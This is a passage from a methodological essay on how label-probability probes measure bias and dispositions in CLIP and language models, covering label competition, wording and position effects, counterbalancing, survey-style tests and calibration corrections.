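Agarwal and colleagues stress that any developer can make up a list of labels for CLIP, and that CLIP will always return something. A developer who builds a security camera system and forgets to include "child" would get the results in the first column of the table. That column is a correct prediction of what the system does, which is a reason not to dismiss it as an artefact. It is much weaker evidence that CLIP has a general tendency to classify children as criminals, because adding "child" to the list removes most of the effect.

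The racial results deserve the same caution:

| Faces | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Each face's racial label competes with the crime labels. If CLIP matches East Asian faces very strongly with "East Asian", "criminal" will rarely win, whatever CLIP associates with crime. For white faces, "white man" may be a weak competitor, since caption writers perhaps seldom mention that someone is white. Readers could check this with the raw similarities, but not with the percentages. Agarwal and colleagues give the racial breakdown only for the list without "child", so it includes all the misclassified children.

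### Changing the cut-off

Agarwal and colleagues also gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and counted every label above a probability cut-off. At a cut-off of 4 percent, the leading labels for both men and women were accurate ones such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

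A second list combined the labels that the image recognition services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. Here too, women got more labels about hair and appearance, such as "blonde", while men got more labels such as "executive" and "doctor". At a lower cut-off of 0.5 percent, the labels most typical of men became "suit" and "tie", possibly because "executive" and "military person" now also appeared for women. This weakened one gender stereotype, whereas lowering the cut-off on the first list had exposed another.

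The low cut-off of 0.5 percent is only slightly above the 0.33 percent that each label would get if CLIP spread its probability evenly over 300 occupations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels at this level were of lower quality, but argue that a difference between men and women is informative even there. That seems right, because random noise would not favour "nanny" for one sex. However, CLIP ranks these labels far below "lawmaker", so a program that displays only the top label would never show them.

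A probability cut-off also means something different on a longer list, because every extra label takes some probability from the rest. The right label is generally harder to pick from a longer list, too. When Agarwal and colleagues had the same version of CLIP identify celebrities, it was right for 59.2 percent of the photographs when choosing from 100 names and 43.3 percent when choosing from 1,000.

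### "Criminal" and "suspicious person"

Birhane and colleagues kept the seven crime and non-human labels from OpenAI's experiment but replaced the 14 race-gender labels with a single one, "human being". Their 597 faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose photographs are much more uniform than FairFace's because everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. To test the effect of more training data, they used open versions of CLIP that had the same design but were trained on either 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs.

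Their headline result is for ViT-L-14, the largest design they tested. With more data, the share of Black men it labelled "criminal" rose from 12 to 77 percent, and the share of Latino men rose from 2 to 71 percent. In the smaller designs, more data mostly reduced these shares.

Birhane and colleagues also published a chart with the change for every label. Its caption calls the values probabilities, but they closely follow the shares of faces for which each label came first. The table below takes its first, second and fourth columns of numbers from that chart. The third column is not in the paper; it is the sum of the first two. ("Thief" and the non-human labels did not change for any group.)

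| Group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | Both crime labels | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | −2 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | −6 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | +2 | −2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | −50 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | +15 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | +41 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | +55 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | −11 | +11 |

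(The chart gives 63 points for Black men where the headline has 65, a discrepancy that makes no difference here.)

For Black men, the rise in "criminal" almost exactly matches the fall in "suspicious person". The model trained on less data already gave a crime label to at least 77 percent of them, and the model trained on more data did the same but mostly used "criminal" instead. The same is true of Latino and White men. If the two labels count as one, more data harmed White women and Latina women most and benefited Asian men a great deal. This is close to the opposite of the headline, which singles out Black and Latino men.

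The two labels are close in meaning, so their similarities to a given face are probably close too. A small shift in the model's text vectors could then be enough to move "criminal" ahead of "suspicious person" for hundreds of faces at once. When only top labels are counted, such a shift appears as a change of 60 or 70 points. The effect can also make a model look better than it is. In ViT-B-32, one of the smaller designs, "criminal" fell by 69 points for Black women when the training data grew, but "suspicious person" rose by 62.

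Much of the original finding still holds. "Criminal" became more common for all eight groups in the large model, and it is a worse thing to call someone than "suspicious person", so a system that shows users the top label would do more harm after the change. In the large model with more data, the label was also more common for Black and Latino men than for White men (61 percent) or Asian men (29 percent). Five times as much data did not reduce the very high rate of crime labels for Black men. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that more data made the large model associate Black and Latino men, in particular, more strongly with crime in general.

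Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily flip the results by choosing other labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym, or using another version of the model. They respond that they made the most standard choices available at every step and still found harm. This is a fair answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't help interpret the results, because a standard list can still contain two labels for one idea and only one label that is not insulting.

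### Two studies with different rankings

In the OpenAI experiment, CLIP gave crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, and more than twice as often to White faces as to Latino ones. Birhane and colleagues found that all their models gave the label "criminal" more often to Black and Latino faces than to White and Asian ones. OpenAI's CLIP gave non-human labels to 14.4 percent of Black faces, while in the later study the rates were close to zero for every group.

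The label lists could explain this. With "white man" and "Latino man" on the list, a crime label has to score higher than a description of the person's race. With only "human being", it has to score higher than a phrase that people rarely use in captions. But the studies also used different photographs and different models with different training data, so we can't tell which factor was responsible. Running both lists on the same photographs and the same model would isolate the effect of the list and take little work. Until then, neither ranking is good evidence about what CLIP models in general associate with a race, because each came from one model and one list.

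### Neutral options for language models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, gave nine language models pairs of questions based on the classic survey experiments, including pairs that differed only in whether they offered "don't know" or a middle answer. The models generally did not change their answers in the way people do, and those trained on human feedback were especially unlike people. Offering "don't know" left the balance of opinion unchanged when people were asked about courts, but it may not do so for a model. The researcher therefore has to run both versions and compare the odds between the original answers.

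An option such as "none of these" can show whether the list is missing something, but only if the model will choose it when it applies. In the shutdown example, a model that would rather ask a question first could choose it over both "accept" and "resist". Exam questions can be used to check whether models choose such an option when they should, because the right answers are known. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) replaced one of the options in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and the models became considerably less accurate. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct answer itself, so that "none of the others" was always right. On MMLU, the models lost more than half of their accuracy on average, though the loss varied enormously from model to model.

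Sánchez Salido and colleagues take this as a sign that models partly recall the answers to well-known tests instead of reasoning them out. Whatever the cause, many models avoid "none of these" even when it is correct, so a probability of only 2 percent on that option does not show that the other options cover what the model would say. Krosnick's respondents similarly kept to the list when their best answer was missing. Newer models may well do better, and a researcher can check the model at hand by including some questions where "none of these" is plainly right.

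### Answers that give themselves away

A label's score depends on its competitors, whose wording can also reveal which answer the researcher is looking for. The best-known case is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, for example about what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. In the multiple-choice version, the program scores true and false answers by the probability the model gives them, and many developers have reported the result as a measure of how truthful their model is. Truthfulness in this sense is a disposition, so the test is a label probability probe.

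Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6 percent accuracy on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. One clue is that the false answers to a question are often variations on one misconception, which makes the true answer the odd one out. A model could therefore score well by picking up on such clues, whether or not it tends to tell the truth.

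Models could exploit the patterns, but the patterns do not seem to have inflated most models' scores much. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a new version that has only two answers per question, one true and one false, so that there is no odd one out. Most models scored about the same on it as on the old one. On other tests, models do seem to use the answers alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction?*, gave four models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points.

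Balepur and colleagues found some evidence that models can guess the missing question from the options, so a high score without the question doesn't always come from superficial cues. The same control is easier to interpret for questions about values or safety. If "accept" beats "resist" by the same margin when the shutdown is removed from the prompt, the margin comes from the two answers themselves rather than the scenario.

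## Experiments that change the wording, order and format

A researcher can also keep the candidate set fixed and change how it is presented, such as the sentence that contains the labels, the order of the options or the letters next to them. If a change doesn't affect the meaning, a score that reflects a real preference should barely change, but many scores do, some by enough to reverse the conclusion.

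### Rewording the sentence

Many bias tests use a template such as "[person] is [trait]". The researcher fills in words for men and women and compares the probabilities. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of four published tests by hand, keeping the gist. A small group of language researchers then voted on which rewordings were acceptable. All four tests used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019.

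In one test, RoBERTa filled in a blank, and the score was the share of traits that it associated more with men than with women. For positive traits, the score was 22 percent with the wording "[person] is [trait]", 67 percent with "was" instead of "is", and 6 percent with "can be described as". For negative traits, the scores were 21, 71 and 3 percent. Positive and negative traits moved together, so the wording seems to have shifted the balance between men and women regardless of the trait. The score includes a correction for the model's general preference for one gender, which should have prevented this shift.

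Anyone who published the result for "is" as a finding about the model's gender bias would be surprised to see it reverse in the past tense, even if "was" is not quite a paraphrase of "is".

In another test, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, for example whether "An accountant bought a car" implies "A woman bought a car". The right answer is always that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. With the original template, the rate of right answers was 11 points lower for women than for men. In the passive voice ("A car was bought by an accountant"), it was 18 points higher for women. The published test contained about two million sentences, all from a single template, so it gives a very precise estimate for that template but no information about any other.

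The sentiment test's results changed less with rewording. Of 40 reworded templates, 27 led to the same verdict as the original, 9 no longer showed a significant difference between men and women, 3 showed one where the original had not, and only 1 reversed the difference.

### Captions, and writing in the picture

CLIP uses templates too, since each label sits inside a caption. Radford and colleagues found that averaging the text vectors of 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small ...", raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points over "A photo of a {label}" alone. They were measuring object recognition, but bias probes are probably sensitive to templates as well, because a new template moves the text vector of every label and even small differences in similarity have a large effect on the odds.

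Irrelevant details of the image can matter even more. In *Language-Biased Image Classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) kept the labels and the caption "a photo of a [label]" fixed and wrote words in red letters across 274 photographs. When the words came from the list of labels, CLIP's top label changed for 74 percent of the images with specific categories and 93 percent with broad ones. When the words were not on the list, it still changed for 28 to 41 percent. A name badge or a shop sign could therefore affect a probe of faces. Uniform studio photographs like those in Birhane and colleagues' study avoid this problem.

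### Letters and places

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place or letter, regardless of its content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 20 models. Its simplest test reordered the answer options in the MMLU exam so that the correct answer always had the same letter. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1 percent with the original order, 68.2 percent when the answer was always A, and 41.2 percent when it was always D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9 percent (D) to 74.2 percent (C). GPT-3.5 was 14 points ahead of LLaMA-30B in the original order, but 3 points behind when the answer was always A.

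This test cannot separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, because the second option is always B. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two more tests, one with the letters shuffled, so that the first option might be C and the second A, and one with the letters removed. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four rates: how often the model was right when the correct answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the normal layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so nearly all of the bias came from the letters.

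An option's position mattered more in some other models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias after the option letters were removed, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not reduce its bias, and having it reason step by step reduced the bias only from 5.5 to 4.5 points.

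### Counterbalancing

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking the question in every order and averaging the results. In the shutdown example, the researcher asks once with "accept" as A and "resist" as B, and once the other way round. Let $L_1$ be the log-odds of "accept" against "resist" in the first order and $L_2$ in the second. If the model has a preference *d* for "accept" and a separate preference *a* for the letter A (or the first place), then

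$$L_1 = d + a, \qquad L_2 = d - a$$

and so

$$d = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 80 percent when it is option A and 40 percent when it is option B. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so their average, *d*, is 0.49 and half their difference, *a*, is 0.90. The model mildly prefers "accept", by odds of about 1.6 to 1, but being option A multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.4. The effect of position is larger than the preference, so the model favours whichever answer is option A.

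Zheng and colleagues' formula for this remedy averages the probabilities instead of the log-odds. Here the two methods nearly agree, at 60 and 62 percent, but they don't always, as three invented models show:

| | "Accept" as A | "Accept" as B | Average probability | Probability from average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Model 3 | 99% | 21% | 60% | 84% |

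All three models have the same average probability, but only Model 1's answers are unaffected by the order. Publishing only the average hides this difference, so it is better to also publish the result for each order, or at least the share of questions on which the most probable option changes with the order.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options, from 2 for two options to 24 for four and 120 for five. Zheng and colleagues suggest using only rotations, which means moving the first option to the end until every option has had every letter. This takes four runs for four options. But rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours. The second option comes directly after the first in three of the four rotations, so if a model judges an option partly by comparing it with the one before it, that effect remains.

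### Forty-three models and the census

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examines what remains of a model's answers once the order of the options is balanced. The study gave 43 models, from the very small GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. It scored each option by the first-token probability of its letter.

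When the answers were in random order, all the models favoured the letter A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer favoured it most strongly. Because of such biases, reversing "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore averaged each answer's probability over all possible orders, or over a sample of them when there were too many. For models that had only been pretrained, the average was close to an even split on every question, regardless of the model's size. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even for GPT-4, the answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

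This undermines the common use of such surveys to find out whose opinions a model represents. A model whose answers are spread nearly evenly will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Earlier research had found that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, which were the groups whose answers were nearest to an even split in the survey it used. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in two larger collections of opinion questions.

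An even split does not prove that a model has no disposition, however. A model without an assigned character has no sex and no health insurance, so it is hard to see what better answer it could give to those questions. The average can also be even because the model chooses A every time, as with Model 3 in a more extreme form. And the measure of evenness, normalised entropy, is not very sensitive near its maximum of 1:

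$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

Here *k* is the number of options. A split of 60 to 40 between two options has an entropy of 0.97, so a value close to 1 can still reflect a mild preference.

These results are also old for this field, and some of the instability may come from reading the model's choice from the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models' choices are more robust when read from their written answers than from first-token scores. Later tests of response bias in newer models have mostly used agree-or-disagree statements, a format familiar from surveys of people.

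### Do models have the same biases as people?

People tend to agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence), and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. If models had the same biases, survey researchers' experience could help to correct for them. Tjuatja and colleagues tested this with 739 pairs of questions, drawing 50 one-letter answers to each question from nine models from 2023. The table, compiled from their full results, shows how many models changed their answers significantly in the same direction as people, changed them significantly in the opposite direction, or showed no significant change.

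| Change to the question | Known effect on people | Same direction | Opposite | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for agreement with one side | More agreement | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove the middle option | More mild answers on both sides | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Add "don't know" beside a middle option | Fewer middle answers | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse the order of the options | Options gain near the top | 3 | 4 | 2 |
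| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | Reluctance to forbid | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No model matched people on all five. Only the three base versions of Llama 2 showed the same order effect as people, and four of the other six models moved the opposite way. As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues introduced typing errors that do not affect people's answers, but every model reacted significantly to at least some of them. Chat models trained on human feedback were less sensitive than their base versions to changes of wording, but more sensitive to typing errors. People are less likely to change their answers when they are sure of them, but seven of the nine models did not show this pattern.

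The match on acquiescence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reworded questions began with phrases like "Wouldn't you agree". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) points out that "no" can be ambiguous after such a phrase. Braun gave five newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, thousands of questions about legal texts. One version was neutral ("Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'"), and others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" For the English questions, Braun concludes that the models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results for German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

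I think Braun's counts suggest the opposite. Braun measured the bias by comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, "void", in the neutral version. That works for "Do you agree", where "no" means "void", but after "Do you disagree" a "no" means "valid". It is safer to compare the two questions with each other. A model that answers by content will say "yes" to exactly one of them, so half of its answers should be "yes". The shares were 65 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, 64 for Gemma 2, 63 for Llama 3.1 8B, 60 for Mistral Small and 49 for GPT-4o. By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o has almost no bias. Braun used only one wording for each version, so other wordings might give different results.

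*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applies the same logic to personality tests. Its main questionnaire measures neuroticism with statements like "I worry about things" and reversed ones like "I keep my cool". Someone who answers by content will agree with one kind and disagree with the other. As with counterbalancing, half the difference between the two averages gives the trait score, and half their sum, measured from the midpoint of the scale, gives the bias. A model that answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 gets a trait score in the middle and a bias of +1.

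Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between the 56 models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences among 20,993 people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements. Unlike acquiescence in people, the bias went in either direction, depending on the model. The models' shares are so high partly because their trait scores differed little, which is plausible for assistants with similar training. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than people overall. The problem has therefore shrunk since 2023, and anyone using a newer model can measure what remains by including reversed statements.

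### Are rankings more stable than scores?

Defenders of these probes reasonably reply that even if a score of 62 percent perhaps should not be taken literally, a comparison between two models is still informative if one scores higher than the other under every wording. This is the assumption of form-resistant correlation again, applied to models instead of groups of people.

Some evidence supports it. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models the same questionnaires repeatedly and found profiles stable enough to help tell the models apart, though less so across languages. In *GYROval*, the most direct test, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half contrast obedient with emancipative values, and the other half contrast sacred with secular ones. A model's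 score is the share of its answers that are emancipative or secular. They tested twenty models, most of them 30 times per scenario. The answers were written choices, but at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, they show roughly which option had the higher probability.

The scenarios covered seven topics and put the model in four roles, including adviser, agent and judge of someone else's behaviour. Eleven of the models were also tested in Russian and at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The table shows the average correlation between the models' rankings under different versions of each factor, where 1 means the same order.

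| What changed | Obedient or emancipative | Sacred or secular |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The average score ranged from 57 percent when the model acted as an agent to 80 percent when it judged someone else. It ranged from 55 to 76 percent across topics. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the rank order holds across all four changes even though the scores change.

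All the correlations are well above chance, but "survives" overstates the result for role, the change that matters most when a company turns a chatbot into an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale. Some of this movement is noise, because each role had only 28 scenarios per scale. However, Didenko and colleagues estimate that perfectly stable models would have reached correlations of about 0.80 and 0.56 across roles, and the observed correlations are clearly below both. Changing the language or temperature mostly preserved the ranking, but it also barely changed the levels, so it is an easier test.

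A more serious weakness is that the order of the two options was fixed. By a rough automatic classification, which could place 141 of the scenarios, the emancipative or secular answer was the second option in 129 and the first in only 12. Suppose a model's preference for second options adds 10 points to their share on every scenario. Its score then rises by

$$10 \times \frac{129 - 12}{141} \approx 8.3 \text{ points}$$

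The overall scores of all twenty models lay within 29 points of each other, so modest differences in position bias could produce much of the ranking. None of the four changes altered the order of the options. A model's position bias could therefore persist across roles and from English to Russian, making the ranking look stable for a reason unrelated to values.

The shifts in level show that the models respond to content, because a pure preference for the second option would give the same score in every role. But most models shifted in the same direction, and a shared shift cannot explain the differences between them. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but this is weak evidence because its records omit the number of scenarios, the models and the size of the effect. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the test in both orders, which would show whether order affects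 the scores of those models.

*GYROval* also used only one prompt template. Didenko and colleagues cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who compared models on 25 tasks using many paraphrases of each prompt. In 15 of the tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced roughly opposite rankings of the models. Didenko and colleagues also cite *PromptEval*, which used 100 templates for MMLU. Scores within a subject varied by about 10 points, but the ranking averaged over all subjects hardly changed. Averaging over many questions probably makes rankings more reliable, at least where the errors differ from question to question. It does not help with a position bias that always favours the same answer. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA-30B with GPT-3.5 shows that such a bias can reverse a ranking.

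### Averaging over paraphrases, and what remains

Researchers can reduce the effect of wording the same way they reduce the effect of order, by averaging over several versions of the question, but this may take many versions. In Seshadri and colleagues' test of gender and traits, the standard deviation across the four rewordings was about 35 points for positive traits. If the rewordings were a random sample of all reasonable ones, their average would have a standard error of 35 divided by the square root of 4, or about 17 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take almost 50 wordings. Adding more names or traits to the same template would not reduce this error.

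When the budget is limited, varying the prompt is usually better than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models judged the quality of other models' answers. Alternating the order of the answers produced slightly more agreement with human judges than repeating one order at the same cost. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 62.5 percent of the time with alternation and 60.9 percent with repetition. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7 and 55.6 percent.

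Some errors remain however many variants are averaged. In *GYROval*, the second option was on average slightly longer than the first and contained more hedging words. Averaging over both orders would cancel a preference for the second position, but not a preference for longer or more cautious answers, because those features move with the text. Paraphrasing the answers can reduce the effect of length and tone if the new versions vary in both. Similarly, twenty rewordings of "I worry about things" will all be affected by the same acquiescence bias unless some of them reverse the statement. Averaging also cannot make up for an answer that is missing from the list.

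Averaging also changes what the score measures. An average over fifty wordings estimates how the model responds to the question in general, which is the right measure for a claim about its disposition. But if a company's agent always receives shutdown notices in one fixed format, the score in that format is more relevant to the company than the average.

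## Calibration and its limits

Researchers often use "calibration" to mean correcting for a model's bias toward short answers and common words. In statistics, the word has an older meaning, which is that predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Confusing the two can make a corrected score look better supported than it is.

In the strict, statistical sense, a model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of 100 answers that it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

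$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average probability}_m\big|$$

In the loose sense, calibration means correcting label scores for a model's tendency to favour some labels regardless of the input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, compare this to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish its goal from that of statistical calibration. This correction can rank the labels better and still leave their probabilities far from observed frequencies.

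### One idea, many wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the researcher replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. The right idea still has most of the probability, but it is split among "USA", "United States" and other wordings, and the rare wording "U.S. of A." gets very little. Common words, by contrast, have an advantage because they score fairly high in almost any context.

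The proposed remedy is to divide an answer's probability by its probability in a neutral context. Holtzman and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short text that calls for the same kind of answer. For the question "The bar closed because", the short text was "because". Estimates made without such a text varied widely.

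In an invented example, a researcher gives a model the text "A customer shouted at the assistant. The assistant's reply was" and compares the probabilities of two next words, which are 0.020 for "aggressive" and 0.010 for "calm". After the neutral text "The reply was", the probabilities are 0.016 and 0.004. The story raises the probability of "aggressive" by a factor of 1.25 and that of "calm" by a factor of 2.5, so "calm" scores higher when each probability is divided by its neutral value.

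Holtzman and colleagues tested this correction on 16 multiple-choice test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. On one science test, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33 to 58 percent.

They also removed the competition by reversing the questions, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each possible cause. In the original direction, "it was 3:30AM" had a much lower log probability than "it was 3 AM" (about −20 against −16) as the reason for the bar closing. In the reversed direction, "the bar closed" had a log probability of about −12 after either cause. This single example works well, but across the whole test, reversal beat ordinary scoring in only four of the eight models, perhaps because the reversed sentences were less natural.

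The correction also performed poorly on some tests. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right ending for a passage, the largest model scored 54 percent with the correction and 77 percent with length normalisation. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and many of them read strangely, so an ending's plausibility without the passage is a useful clue. Dividing by the neutral probability removes that clue.

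### Content-free inputs

Zhao and colleagues proposed a similar method called contextual calibration. Their prompts contained a few worked examples, such as one film review labelled "Negative" and one labelled "Positive", followed by the review to classify. To measure the model's bias, they replaced the last review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent.

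They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, so that the labels scored equally for "N/A". With this prompt, a real review counts as positive only if "Positive" gets more than 61.8 percent. This method ranks the labels in the same order as Holtzman and colleagues' formula if that formula uses "N/A" as the neutral text.

GPT-3 was biased toward labels that appeared often in the worked examples or near the end of them, and toward common words. On a test with equal numbers of texts in 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, for example from 43.9 to 73.9 percent for the largest GPT-3 on news topics without worked examples. On that test, the correction did almost as well as the best weights Zhao and colleagues could find using the right answers.

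Several content-free inputs worked, though not equally well. In an experiment on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5 percent without correction, 69.1 percent with "the" as the content-free input, and 79.4 percent with "the man." On news topics, "abc" gave 57.3 percent, and an average over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string gave 66.5 percent. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead used random words from the texts to be classified, so that the input would reflect the subject matter. When the right answers are known, a researcher can choose the input that gives the best accuracy.

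### Corrections for length

Length normalisation divides an answer's log probability by its number of tokens, which gives the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it may work for much the same reason as their own correction. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens is a crude estimate of how improbable the answer is in general.

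Scoring answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities can overcorrect for length when the end of a long answer is predictable. Suppose "resist" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and the four tokens of "ask the supervisor first" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The sequence probabilities are 0.10 and 0.020, so "resist" is five times as probable. The geometric means are 0.10 and 0.38, so the longer answer scores almost four times as high, largely because "supervisor first" is easy to predict once the answer has begun.

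Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, propose counting only the tokens where the listed labels diverge. In the example, that leaves the first token of each answer, and "resist" leads by 2 to 1. On five text classification tests, all the rules were about 72 percent accurate when the models answered in plain text. When the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, ordinary length normalisation lowered accuracy from 71.3 to 68.1 percent, while the version that skipped the predictable tokens reached 71.5 percent.

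Length normalisation does not remove a model's preference for common words. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore takes the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities, then applies contextual calibration to the result.

### More probability on the list

Listing the candidate answers in the prompt is another way to reduce the probability that a model gives to other wordings, but it lowered accuracy in some of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. Across their prompts for MMLU, accuracy and the total probability on the candidate answers had a rank correlation of −0.84 for two models without instruction tuning, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. For the two strongest tuned models, the correlation was 0.98 or higher.

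One of their experiments suggests why candidate mass can be high when accuracy is low. When they showed the models the answer options without the question, candidate mass rose from 0 to 67 percent on average, but accuracy remained close to chance. Adding the question raised accuracy by 12 points and mass by only 3. So a high candidate mass mostly reflects the list in the prompt, while the models' ranking of the answers depends more on the question.

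Wiegreffe and colleagues tested Holtzman and colleagues' correction on newer models. It always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest tuned models, which do best with the options in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the formula penalises an answer that suits many different questions, and they advise against using it with instruction-tuned models.

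### CLIP's temperature

Temperature scaling adjusts CLIP's multiplier of 100. The researcher divides the scaled similarities by a number *T*, the temperature, chosen to make the correct labels for a set of images as probable as possible. A temperature above 1 brings the label probabilities closer together. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels for an image, so accuracy stays the same. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) explains that choosing the temperature normally requires labelled images.

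Papers disagree about how well calibrated CLIP is with its standard multiplier. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) describes the original CLIP as well calibrated, while *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) calls CLIP miscalibrated. The size of the error depends partly on the version. Levine and colleagues measured calibration errors of 3 to 7 percentage points for versions trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, and about 27 points for two versions trained on far fewer.

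One temperature per model works fairly well across label lists. Levine and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and found that nearly the same value was best for tests with 10, 100 and 397 labels. The best values were about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, equivalent to multipliers of about 65 and 74. For one model, the ImageNet temperature reduced the average error from 6.3 to 2.2 points, while fitting a temperature to each test separately reduced it to 0.9.

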